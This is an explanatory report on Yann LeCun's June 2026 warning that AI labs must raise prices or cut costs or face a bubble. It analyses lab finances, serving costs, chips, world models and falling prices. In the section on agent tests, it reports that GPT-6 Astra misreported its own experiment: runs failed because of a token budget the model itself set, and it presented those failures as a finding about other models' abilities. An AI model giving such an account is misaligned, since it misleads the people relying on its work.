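# Yann LeCun's June 2026 warning that AI labs must raise prices, cut costs or face a bubble explosion

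## What LeCun said in June 2026

Yann LeCun is a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Techzine's *Former Meta AI chief calls Musk’s xAI a failure* attributes his fame mostly to convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to recognise patterns. He ran AI research at Meta before founding AMI Labs, a start-up that builds "world models" (systems that learn to predict how an environment changes) to compete with the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

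On 18 June 2026 the business broadcaster CNBC published an interview with LeCun, who was in Paris for VivaTech, Europe's largest start-up and technology conference. Many of the outlets that picked it up led with his description of Elon Musk's AI company xAI as "kind of a failure". He also warned that frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, lose money and rely on investors to cover the shortfall. He said this has to end in higher prices, lower costs or "a big bubble explosion". A bubble is a period in which asset prices and investment far exceed what later earnings can justify. Nolan (2026), in *Europe's AI wake-up call*, presented him as the counterpoint to the conference's headliner, Jeff Bezos, who had told the audience that AI would bring a labour shortage.

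LeCun spoke six days after SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, went public in the largest stock-market debut in history. SpaceX raised $75 billion and ended its first day of trading worth around $2.2 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *What to Know About SpaceX’s Record-Breaking IPO* (2026). The shares closed 19% above their offer price of $135, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent regulators a draft S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. OpenAI announced its own draft on 8 June in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), which said a listing "may be a while". Only the regulator sees the accounts in a confidential filing, so when LeCun said that all these companies were losing money, only SpaceX had published its accounts, which showed a $2.5 billion operating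 loss in its AI segment for the first quarter. Anthropic's figures became public on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

### The argument

The fullest quotation is in eWeek's *Godfather of AI Says Musk's xAI Is a 'Failure'* (2026), from the day after the interview. In LeCun's order, the steps are these:

1. Prices are rising: "The prices are going up of those AI services".
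2. The cost of running the services is falling, "but not nearly fast enough".
3. As a result, "all of those companies are losing money".
4. Someone else pays the difference: "the use for most people is funded by the investors".
5. This cannot last: "That can't go on for a very long right?"

He then said that the labs will have to charge more or spend less, or there will be "a big bubble explosion".

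In steps 1 and 2, the gap between costs and prices narrows as prices rise and costs fall. LeCun thinks investors will lose patience before it closes. That claim is more modest than "AI cannot pay for itself", but harder to test, because it depends on how fast prices rise, how fast costs fall and how long investors are willing to wait.

The outlets also paraphrased, without quoting, another of LeCun's premises. He granted that current systems are very good at coding and mathematics, but thought they cost too much to run relative to what most users will pay, according to Paul (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Elon Musk’s xAI ‘Kind Of A Failure’*. TechSpot put it more strongly, describing the expense as "far above" what users will generally pay. If most users will not pay what the service costs, a lab cannot solve the problem by raising prices, the first of his three outcomes, except with customers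 such as programmers who value the product highly. Otherwise, cutting costs is the only way to avoid a bubble explosion. LeCun did not rank the three outcomes or say which he expected.

### How the reports changed it

Reports differ slightly in how they quote LeCun's final sentence. eWeek's version begins "They're going to have to", while TechSpot and CleanTechnica's *Trillion-Dollar AI Bubble On Verge Of Popping?* (2026) put "Labs like OpenAI and Anthropic" inside the quotation marks instead. His argument is the same in both versions, but only the second has him naming the two labs at that point. All three outlets give his earlier phrase as "all of those companies".

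Changes to LeCun's two remedies matter more. In the subheading of The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure*, the labs face an explosion "unless they raise prices". Paul's summary bullet likewise gives only that remedy, though both writers mention cutting costs further down. Nolan mentioned only costs, reporting that LeCun warned of a bubble if companies fail to bring them down fast enough. WinBuzzer's *Yann LeCun Warns AI Labs Face Cost-Driven Bubble Risk* (2026) said labs must cut costs *and* raise prices. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic* has the best short version: cut costs or raise prices. LeCun's spoken sentence could be stretched to fit WinBuzzer's reading, but "or" makes more sense because either remedy, taken far enough, closes a gap between price and cost.

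The missing outcome changes what counts as evidence. Suppose a lab charges $1.00 for a task that costs it $1.30 to run, then finds a way to run the task for 40 cents and drops its price to 50 cents. The lab has done what LeCun actually asked for, but under the "must raise prices" version it has moved in the wrong direction.

Two outlets also got the direction of costs wrong, or at least muddied it. Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun calls Elon Musk's xAI a 'failure'* (2026) opened with LeCun warning about "rising costs", then quoted him saying that the cost of running the services is going down. The Next Web wrote that the services are "getting more expensive to run than the labs can charge for", directly above the same quotation. LeCun didn't say so, but a lab's total bill can rise while the cost of each request falls, if use grows faster than unit costs drop. WinBuzzer described the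 same effect for customers, whose bills rise even as unit prices fall because agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) call the model repeatedly. If running costs were rising, LeCun would be describing a gap that might never close, and his second remedy, cutting costs, would look hopeless.

Tech Newsday also softened the ending by reporting LeCun's "big bubble explosion" as "a significant market correction". Investors commonly use the latter phrase for a fall of about 10%, and LeCun's wording sounds like a larger fall.

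### What he left out

The quoted remarks on the industry's economics contain no figures, and "not nearly fast enough" means very little without them. For example, a lab might charge $1.00 for a task that costs it $1.30. If its prices rise 5% a year and its running costs fall 20% a year, after one year it charges $1.05 for a task costing $1.04 and no longer loses money on it. If prices rise 2% a year and costs fall 3%, it is still losing money after five years. Both cases fit LeCun's description, in which prices go up and costs come down, but only the slower one gives investors much reason to worry.

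He also did not say what he meant by "price". It could be the price of a monthly subscription, a finished task, or a token, which is the short piece of text or data that a model processes and the unit labs usually bill by. In step 1, prices may be rising by one of these measures and falling by another. WinBuzzer reported that prices per million tokens across large providers had fallen in one year from about $10 to $2.50, which is hard to reconcile with prices "going up" unless LeCun meant a different unit.

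He gave no date beyond "very long", and he did not define the bubble. Its bursting could mean a collapse in the labs' share prices, the bankruptcy of one lab or a halt to data-centre building, each of which would hurt different people. His claims about "all of those companies" and "most people" are clear enough to check. One profitable frontier lab would refute the first. The second is easier to defend because it concerns the number of users rather than revenue, and a great many people use chatbots without paying.

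### A lab's accounts in one line

Making a model is training. Running the finished model to answer requests is inference. Both use compute, meaning the computing capacity of chips in data centres. A lab's serving cost is what it spends on inference for its users, mainly on chips, power and data centres. With those terms, a lab's accounts come down to this:

> operating result = revenue − serving cost − training, research and other costs

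The result is the lab's operating profit, or its operating loss if negative. Net profit or loss also includes tax and financing items, such as changes in the paper value of notes that investors can convert into shares. These items can make a lab's *net* loss far larger than its operating loss. Gross margin is revenue minus serving cost, as a share of revenue, and excludes training and research costs.

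A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a fast-growing company's run rate is well above the revenue it has actually earned. According to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI was taking in about $1.7 billion a month at the end of 2025, a run rate of over $20 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was about $13.1 billion. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres, and it is deducted from the operating result year by year as the assets wear out. A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, and most of its cost is recorded only once the capacity is in use.

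Sevilla and colleagues also applied the identity to a real case. They estimated OpenAI's revenue and costs for the four months of late 2025 in which GPT-5 was its leading model. Revenue was about $6 billion and serving cost about $4 billion, which left a gross margin of around 30%, compared with the 60 to 80% typical of software companies. Staff, marketing and administration took most of the $2 billion gross profit, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research spending. Research cost about $5 billion in just the four months before GPT-5's release, two and a half times that gross profit. Sevilla and colleagues concede that nobody can cleanly assign research spending to a single model, so the $5 billion is only an illustration.

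### Two meanings of "funded by the investors"

LeCun's fourth step can mean two different things, and a lab's total loss does not show which one is true. Consider two hypothetical labs, each with annual revenue of $100 million. Lab A spends $130 million a year on serving its users and $70 million on everything else. Lab B spends $60 million on serving its users and $140 million on everything else. Each loses $100 million a year, and investors cover the loss.

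At Lab A the investors pay part of the cost of every answer. Its gross margin is minus 30%, so users pay less than the electricity and chips they consume. At Lab B users pay more than that, with a gross margin of 40%, and the investors are paying for the next model. The two labs respond quite differently to the same events:

| Change from the starting point | Lab A (sells below serving cost) | Lab B (sells above serving cost) |
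|---|---|---|
| None | −$100m | −$100m |
| Use doubles at the same price and unit cost | −$130m | −$60m |
| Cost of serving each request halves | −$35m | −$70m |
| Training, research and other costs halve | −$65m | −$30m |
| Prices rise 30% and no customer leaves | −$70m | −$70m |

If both labs stopped all spending on training, research and everything else, Lab A would still lose $30 million a year, while Lab B would make $40 million. Growth would therefore increase Lab A's losses but improve Lab B's finances, so Lab A has to charge more, run its model more cheaply or ration its use. Lab B can do any of those things, but it can also slow its research or wait for revenue to grow.

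LeCun's wording suggests a lab like Lab A. He went from the cost of *running* the services directly to the losses ("And so"), and then to investors funding people's *use*. That inference holds only if labs charge less than it costs to serve their users. A loss alone doesn't show that they do, and the estimates for 2025 look more like Lab B.

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference, leaving a surplus of $1.8 billion. After $4.1 billion for training and other research compute and $2.9 billion for staff and other expenses, the estimated loss was about $5.2 billion. These numbers are based on press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates "somewhat speculative". Anthropic's later prospectus doesn't fully resolve the uncertainty. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the market-research firm Sacra,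 the prospectus's line for compute and infrastructure covers more than serving customers, so gross margin can't be calculated directly from it.

OpenAI is a slightly odder case because so many of its users pay nothing. By the press figures that Sevilla and colleagues use, it spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on serving paying users and around $4 billion on serving free ones. Its revenue of $13.1 billion exceeded the cost of serving both groups, so on these figures the paying customers covered the free ones, and investors' money went on research and other expenses. OpenAI's gross margin also depends heavily on how free users are counted. It is about a third if the cost of serving them is included, but a company that booked that cost as marketing could report about two thirds. If most people pay nothing, LeCun is right that most people's use costs more than they pay, but that doesn't mean investors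 cover the difference.

### Why the remedy differs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended the Lab B kind of loss with a stylised example, relayed in Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. A lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and the model then brings in $200 million. If each model were a company, this one would be profitable. But the lab is also paying for a successor that costs ten times as much, so its accounts show a large loss, with $200 million coming in and $1 billion going out.

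The LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* argues that AI labs lose money because their compute is growing so fast, and that they would break even once that growth slowed. At a gross margin of 50%, a lab that uses half its compute to serve customers earns enough to pay for the other half, which it can spend on research. This no longer holds if the lab needs three times as much compute next year. Half of next year's compute is one and a half times everything the lab has today, so a lab that wants to spend as much compute on research now as it will need for serving customers next year would need more than it has, and more than its revenue could pay for.

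The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model stays on sale long enough to earn back its cost. Sevilla and colleagues doubt that GPT-5 did, because a Google model had arguably overtaken it within three months. A lab in that position can cut its research spending, but it risks losing customers to competitors that don't. So "cut costs" is good advice for Lab B as well as Lab A, but it means cutting training and research, which no lab wants to do first and which are not the costs LeCun was talking about.

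Lab B also has an option that LeCun didn't list, which is to increase customers' total spending through more use, without raising prices. Three months before the interview, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) had also predicted that the subsidies "won't last forever", partly because investors in public companies would demand growing earnings and wider margins. But Axios expected the cost of AI to keep falling, and said that customers' *total* spending had to rise. More use can be enough for a lab that sells above its serving cost, provided that use grows faster than the research bill. If a lab sells below its serving cost, more use increases its losses.

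## LeCun's earlier view of the bubble and his company's stake

Seven months before the CNBC interview, LeCun gave a much calmer answer about the bubble. On 6 November 2025 he joined a panel at the Financial Times' Future of AI Summit in London with five other winners of that year's Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering, including Hinton, Bengio and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Singju Post published a transcript of the panel, in which the moderator asked whether the investment in AI was justified. LeCun's answer circulated again in May 2026, so it can look more recent than it is.

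LeCun said that from several points of view AI was not in a bubble. Developers still had many applications to build on large language models ("there's a lot to milk there"), and he thought this justified the investment in both software and infrastructure. He said that once everybody had a smart wearable device to help them through the day, serving them all would take an enormous amount of computing, so "the investment is not wasted". He saw a bubble only in the belief that developers could push language models to human-level intelligence. He thought reaching that level would take a few scientific breakthroughs, and said nobody had yet built a robot nearly as smart as a cat.

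LeCun agreed with Huang about demand. Huang had just contrasted AI with the dot-com boom, saying that telecoms companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed and most of it sat unused, whereas almost every AI chip was in use. Bengio was more guarded and warned of financial consequences if progress fell short of expectations.

### Whether he changed his mind

| Question | November 2025 | June 2026 |
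|---|---|---|
| Are language models useful? | Yes, with many applications still to build | Yes, especially for coding and mathematics |
| Will they reach human-level intelligence? | No | No |
| Is the spending on infrastructure justified? | Yes, because future use will need it | No general answer, but he said xAI has to rent out its data centres to recoup their cost |
| Do users pay enough to cover the cost? | He did not say | No, investors fund most people's use |
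| What is the bubble? | The belief that language models will reach human level | He did not define it, but it explodes if labs neither raise prices nor cut costs |

LeCun mostly kept his earlier claims and added a new one. At VivaTech in June 2026, he repeated his doubts about human-level intelligence. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he called language models useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but said "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. He blamed a monoculture in Silicon Valley, where the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying something else. So he still believed in the 2025 bubble when he warned of another one. In the CNBC remarks that outlets reported, he neither mentioned his earlier answer nor explained the new emphasis.

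The two warnings are compatible because the 2025 answer was about demand and the 2026 one was about profit. Companies can lose money on a service even when demand for it keeps every data centre busy. Anthropic and Google rent capacity in xAI's Memphis data centres, for example, so the chips there are in use, but LeCun thinks xAI can't recover their cost any other way.

To see how the two bubbles differ, suppose a lab earns a profit of $10 billion a year and investors normally pay 20 times annual profit for such a company, making it worth $200 billion. If the stock market values it at $1 trillion, the other $800 billion depends on hopes for something much better than today's models. LeCun doubted those hopes in November 2025, while in June 2026 he doubted that labs were making a profit in the first place. Although he didn't connect the two doubts, they are probably related, because investors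 who gave up on human-level AI would have less reason to keep covering a lab's losses.

The two positions are still in some tension. In 2025 LeCun said that everyday use justified the investment, and in 2026 he said that these systems cost more to run than most users will pay. If that never changed, a billion people wearing AI glasses would only increase the losses. Both statements can be true only if running costs eventually fall far enough. His complaint that they are not falling fast enough suggests that he expects them to get there, but later than investors will tolerate. If so, he became more worried about timing but did not change his opinion of language models.

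### The technical premise

LeCun gave CNBC two reasons to doubt the labs' bet on agents. First, he does not expect "generalized reliable agentic systems" until developers build them on world models. Second, he said that running today's systems *at this level of performance* costs far more than users are willing to pay, according to a translated quotation in *“AI教父”最新警告*, a report by 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The qualification about performance matters because a lab can always offer a smaller, cheaper model. LeCun's complaint seems to be that most people won't pay for models good enough to work as agents.

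Evidence that agents are unreliable doesn't prove that they are too expensive, or vice versa, but unreliability does add to costs. If each attempt at a task costs $2 in computing and the agent succeeds half the time, each finished task costs $4 on average, plus the wages of whoever checks the work. At a success rate of 95%, a finished task costs about $2.10 and needs less checking. More reliable agents would therefore help the labs' finances, whether world models or something else made them reliable.

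A language model learns by predicting the next token of text, while a world model learns by predicting what an environment will do next, including after a particular action. LeCun's design for a world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers that describes it. A predictor uses those numbers and a possible action to predict the numbers for the next frame. Training adjusts the system to shrink the difference between the prediction and the encoder's output for the real next frame. Giving every frame the same numbers would also shrink the difference, so training has to penalise that. To plan, the system runs many sequences of actions through the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

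JEPAs appeal to LeCun's company mainly because they never have to predict individual pixels. In a text that Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) reproduces, the company argues that much of what cameras and other sensors record is unpredictable, and that models that try to generate all of it do not work well. For example, nobody can predict every ripple in a glass of water, but a useful model should predict a spill when the glass tips over.

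Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun also told the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026 that a small child learns more about the world by looking around than even the largest chatbot can learn from everything written on the internet. This may well be true, and it is a good reason to train robots on video, but it is a weaker reason to think that an agent needs the same knowledge to do bookkeeping.

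### What agents could do by late 2026

Evidence from late 2026 supports LeCun more on reliability than on generality. In October, Epoch AI tested the reliability of six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

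The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, even though it had plenty of examples to copy. But Hong and colleagues dropped a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

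A second round in November covered newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported an average of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and prefer their own output to better human work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

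These results fit LeCun's claim that reliable general agents do not exist yet, but they don't show that a missing world model is the reason. An agent that foresaw the consequences of its actions might have noticed that a small token budget would cut answers off, which is roughly LeCun's point. But Epoch AI did not test for causes, and more ordinary training might also fix the mistake. Fable's average rose from 65% to 82% between the two rounds. If Epoch AI set and graded both rounds the same way, that is a large improvement in about a month from a model of the type LeCun calls a dead end.

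The best evidence against him comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player must work out by acting, without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Learning how an unfamiliar environment responds to your actions is very close to what LeCun says an agent needs a world model for. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for the previous model.

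All of this happened on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks done with a computer. So the strong version of LeCun's premise, that agents built on language models can't cope with unfamiliar environments, looks wrong for digital environments and remains open for physical ones.

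LeCun could reply that a model which learns the rules of a new game must have formed an internal world model. That would preserve the premise, but it would also remove the reason to prefer his method, because the labs would be getting world models from the systems they already train. Bengio had made a related point on the London panel, saying people should stop calling these systems language models because developers now also train them to act through long sequences of steps.

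Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They built their benchmark around fields where they think a frontier model is worth the most, such as chip design, cybersecurity, law and finance. They therefore agree with LeCun about many uses, but not all. Their claim is also about the price customers pay, which may be well above what the model costs to run.

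### Whether world models would be cheaper

If language models cost too much to run, a cheaper system would be an obvious answer, and researchers have reported large efficiency gains for JEPA. French Tech Journal describes two systems. LeWorldModel, which LeCun wrote with Lucas Maes and others, has only about 15 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pre-trained models. HWM combines a world model for long-range planning with one for short-range planning. It raised a robot arm's success rate at picking up and placing objects from 0% to 70%, using a quarter to a third of the planning compute.

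Both figures come from planning physical movements, but the labs LeCun warned about mostly sell text, code and office work. Testing his economic argument would mean giving a world-model system and a language-model agent the same job, such as fixing a software bug, and comparing the cost per finished task, which neither project did. LeWorldModel is tiny compared with a frontier language model, but it also does a much narrower job, so it doesn't show what a world model able to draft a contract would cost.

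LeCun's own company is aiming at other jobs first. In March 2026 he told Knees and Holtermann (2026), in *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, that it planned partnerships in robotics, wearable devices and industrial manufacturing. It could succeed in all three fields without making a chatbot or a coding agent cheaper to run.

### AMI Labs and the conflict of interest

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), announced in its *Official launch* (2026) on 10 March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. It was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Cathay Capital's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026). That puts its value afterwards at about $4.5 billion and the new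 investors' share at just under 23%.

Five investors led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures, Singapore's state investor Temasek, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part. LeCun chairs AMI Labs. Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran the French health-technology company Nabla. AMI Labs and Cathay Capital did not disclose the size of LeCun's stake.

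The Next Web objected on the day of the interview that LeCun's warning also promotes his own alternative. His company, AMI Labs, raised its money on the thesis that the models OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell are a dead end. If investors and researchers lose faith in language models, some of their money and talent may move to him. The article called him "the least disinterested person to say it", but added that this does not make him wrong.

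The reply is correct but narrow. LeCun's motive does not change a lab's revenue or costs, so it does not settle whether his arithmetic is right. The Next Web also defended LeCun by saying that people widely acknowledge the problem he describes. This is less convincing, because agreement that the labs lose money does not show that they sell below their serving cost.

His interests are also more mixed than the objection implies. AMI Labs had no revenue when it began raising money, and Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, reported that the company's valuation had added to worries about an AI bubble. If the bubble burst, AMI Labs, a young company that depends on investors, would probably have much more trouble raising its next round. Nvidia, one of its backers, earns a great deal from the spending that LeCun says can't go on.

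His calmer answer in 2025 also suited his position at the time. He still worked for Meta, which was spending heavily on data centres and selling smart glasses, the sort of wearable device he cited to justify the investment. Twelve days later, he confirmed that he was leaving. But his doubts about language models are older than his company. Smith recalled him saying on a podcast earlier in 2025 that scaling them up would not lead to human-level AI. He founded AMI Labs to pursue research he had already been doing at Meta, so it is more likely that his beliefs led him to start the company than the reverse.

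LeCun's stake is a good reason to discount the parts of his warning that rest on his judgement, such as what counts as "fast enough" and how long investors will wait. The stake doesn't weaken his claim that the labs lose money, because anyone can check that against their accounts.

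## How fast the cost of running the models is falling

LeCun said that the cost of running AI services is coming down, "but not nearly fast enough". Researchers' estimates of the decline range from about 40% to more than 90% a year. The estimates differ mostly because some track the price of a token and others track the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. Hardly anyone outside the labs can see what a lab itself spends.

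### What a token costs to produce

A chip in a data centre costs about the same per hour whether it is busy or idle, because most of the expense is the chip itself, the building and the power connection. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many tokens the chip produces in that hour:

> cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chip ÷ millions of tokens it produces per hour

If a chip costs $3 an hour, produces 1,000 tokens a second while working, and works half the time (50% utilisation), it would produce 1.8 million tokens an hour, at about $1.67 per million. At 90% utilisation, a million tokens would cost 93 cents, and at 25% they would cost $3.33.

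In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst note for the financial-data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) traces the high cost of writing text to the chip's memory. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the entire model from memory. Suppose the model takes up 100 gigabytes and the chip reads 15 terabytes a second. It can read the model 150 times a second, so a single user gets 150 tokens a second. If the chip costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost $5.56 even at full utilisation.

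But one pass through the model can serve many users, which is called batching. With 20 requests in a batch, the chip produces 3,000 tokens a second, and a million tokens cost 28 cents. A lab with plenty of traffic can therefore sell tokens at a price that would lose money for a lab with little traffic.

Memory limits how many users a chip can serve in one batch. The chip also has to store and read a separate working memory for each conversation, which grows with the length of the text, so fewer long conversations fit. Bigger batches also make each user wait longer for the next token. Reading a prompt costs less per token than writing an answer because the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens in parallel. In July 2026 Anthropic charged five times as much for output as for input on Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI charged six times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol.

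Rolfes estimated that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve. Opus 4.8 sold for $25, which would give a gross margin of about 70%. Rolfes then applied the $7 midpoint to much cheaper models, including GPT-5.6 Luna at $6, and concluded that they sell at a loss. That conclusion is hard to believe because cheap models are usually smaller and cost less to run. Soon afterwards, OpenAI cut Luna's output price to $1.20, which it credited to more efficient serving, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*. If Luna really cost $7 to serve, the new price would cover less than 20% of the cost.

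### Ways to cut the cost

Several methods reduce how much the chip has to read or calculate for each token. One is to store the model's parameters at lower numerical precision. Going from 8 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks the 100-gigabyte model above to 50 gigabytes, so the chip can read it in half the time, though the answers may be slightly worse.

A lab can also build a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. A small router picks which ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared such models with conventional "dense" ones on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. The comparison covered only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mixture-of-experts models were generally the better value at higher scores, and dense models at the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues caution that the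 mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of the gap.

In speculative decoding, a small model quickly drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those consistent with its own predictions. This cuts the cost per token three- to fivefold, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

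Caching saves the work of processing the same text twice. It matters most for agents, which resend nearly the same text at every step with a little added at the end. To benefit, an operator has to route each conversation to a machine that already holds its cache. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations can also overflow the chip's fast memory, so the operator has to move part of the cache to slower storage and back.

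Sending easy requests to a cheaper model can save as much as any of these. If 80% of requests go to a model that costs a tenth as much to run, the average cost per request falls by 72%. The difficulty is knowing in advance which requests are easy.

These savings multiply, so a lab that halves the size of its model's parameters from 8 bits to 4 and gets a threefold gain from speculative decoding could cut its cost per token to a sixth. But each saving is largely a one-off, because a lab can't go from 8 bits to 4 twice. Costs keep falling only as long as researchers find new methods or chips improve.

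### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of AI chips to serve agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also counts memory and the links between chips, which often limit inference more than arithmetic does. It measures capacity, not cost, and better chips usually cost more.

A lab that designs its own chip can also lower the hourly cost, because it no longer pays a chipmaker's full profit margin. On 24 June 2026, six days after CNBC published LeCun's interview, OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip designed for inference, not training. OpenAI (2026) claimed that its performance per watt in early tests was "substantially better" than that of the best existing chips. OpenAI planned to start serving customers with the chip later in the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires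 up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

Shan and colleagues published the first detailed measurements two months later. When running open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño produced more tokens per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips in almost every scenario. But Blackwell is a generation old, and Shan and colleagues think its successor, Vera Rubin, is the fairer comparison. Jalapeño also produced more tokens per watt than Vera Rubin, but only about as many tokens per dollar.

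Performance per watt matters to OpenAI because its data centres are short of electricity, and a more efficient chip lets it serve more users from the same site. Tokens per dollar is more relevant to LeCun's argument. Jalapeño could still beat Vera Rubin on that measure, because Vera Rubin's results already included speculative decoding and Jalapeño's did not. Part of Jalapeño's saving also comes from paying Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's higher one. This switch lowers OpenAI's costs just as better engineering would, but OpenAI can make it only once.

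The measurements have some weaknesses. OpenAI supplied all the figures, and Shan and colleagues checked runs in its laboratory but did not run their full set of tests. The tests used single exchanges of about 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, which are much easier to serve than agents' long, repetitive conversations. The models tested were smaller or older than the best open-weight ones.

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip came too late to affect the costs LeCun was describing. OpenAI expected to install only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and Shan and colleagues expect most of the production at the end of 2027. Investors may not wait that long if they are as impatient as LeCun thinks.

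### How fast prices have fallen

The cost of running models falls fastest when measured by the cheapest way to get a fixed result. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

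In Roodman and Bye's most striking example, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for about $0.0004. The rate of decline varies with the task, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that labs can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

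Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token, then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time. Counting tokens matters because a model that reasons at length can be expensive per answer even if its price per token is low. Costs again fell fastest for the newest abilities, dropping 31-fold a year in the top range of GPQA Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

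Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, got a much lower figure by measuring how fast the price of a token fell across the whole market, after adjusting for quality. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model ability estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token of constant quality fell by about 40% a year. The estimate is rough, and other reasonable ways of handling errors in the ability scale gave falls of 29% to 59% a year.

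Zhu also found that labs rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and those prices fell by only about 7% a year. Quality-adjusted prices fell because labs kept launching better models at similar prices, while the average posted price rose by about 7% a year. So LeCun was right that prices were going up if he meant posted prices.

| What the price is for | Change in a year | What $1.00 of it costs a year later |
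|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score that models have only just reached | falls 75-fold | 1.3 cents |
| A fixed benchmark score, on average (Roodman and Bye's method) | falls 13-fold | 8 cents |
| A benchmark score that models reached two years ago | falls 4.7-fold | 21 cents |
| A fixed benchmark score, 2024–25 (Gundlach and colleagues' method) | falls 5- to 10-fold | 10 to 20 cents |
| A token of constant quality, across the market | falls about 1.7-fold | 60 cents |
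| Running the newest frontier models, 2024–25 | rises 3- to 18-fold | $3 to $18 |

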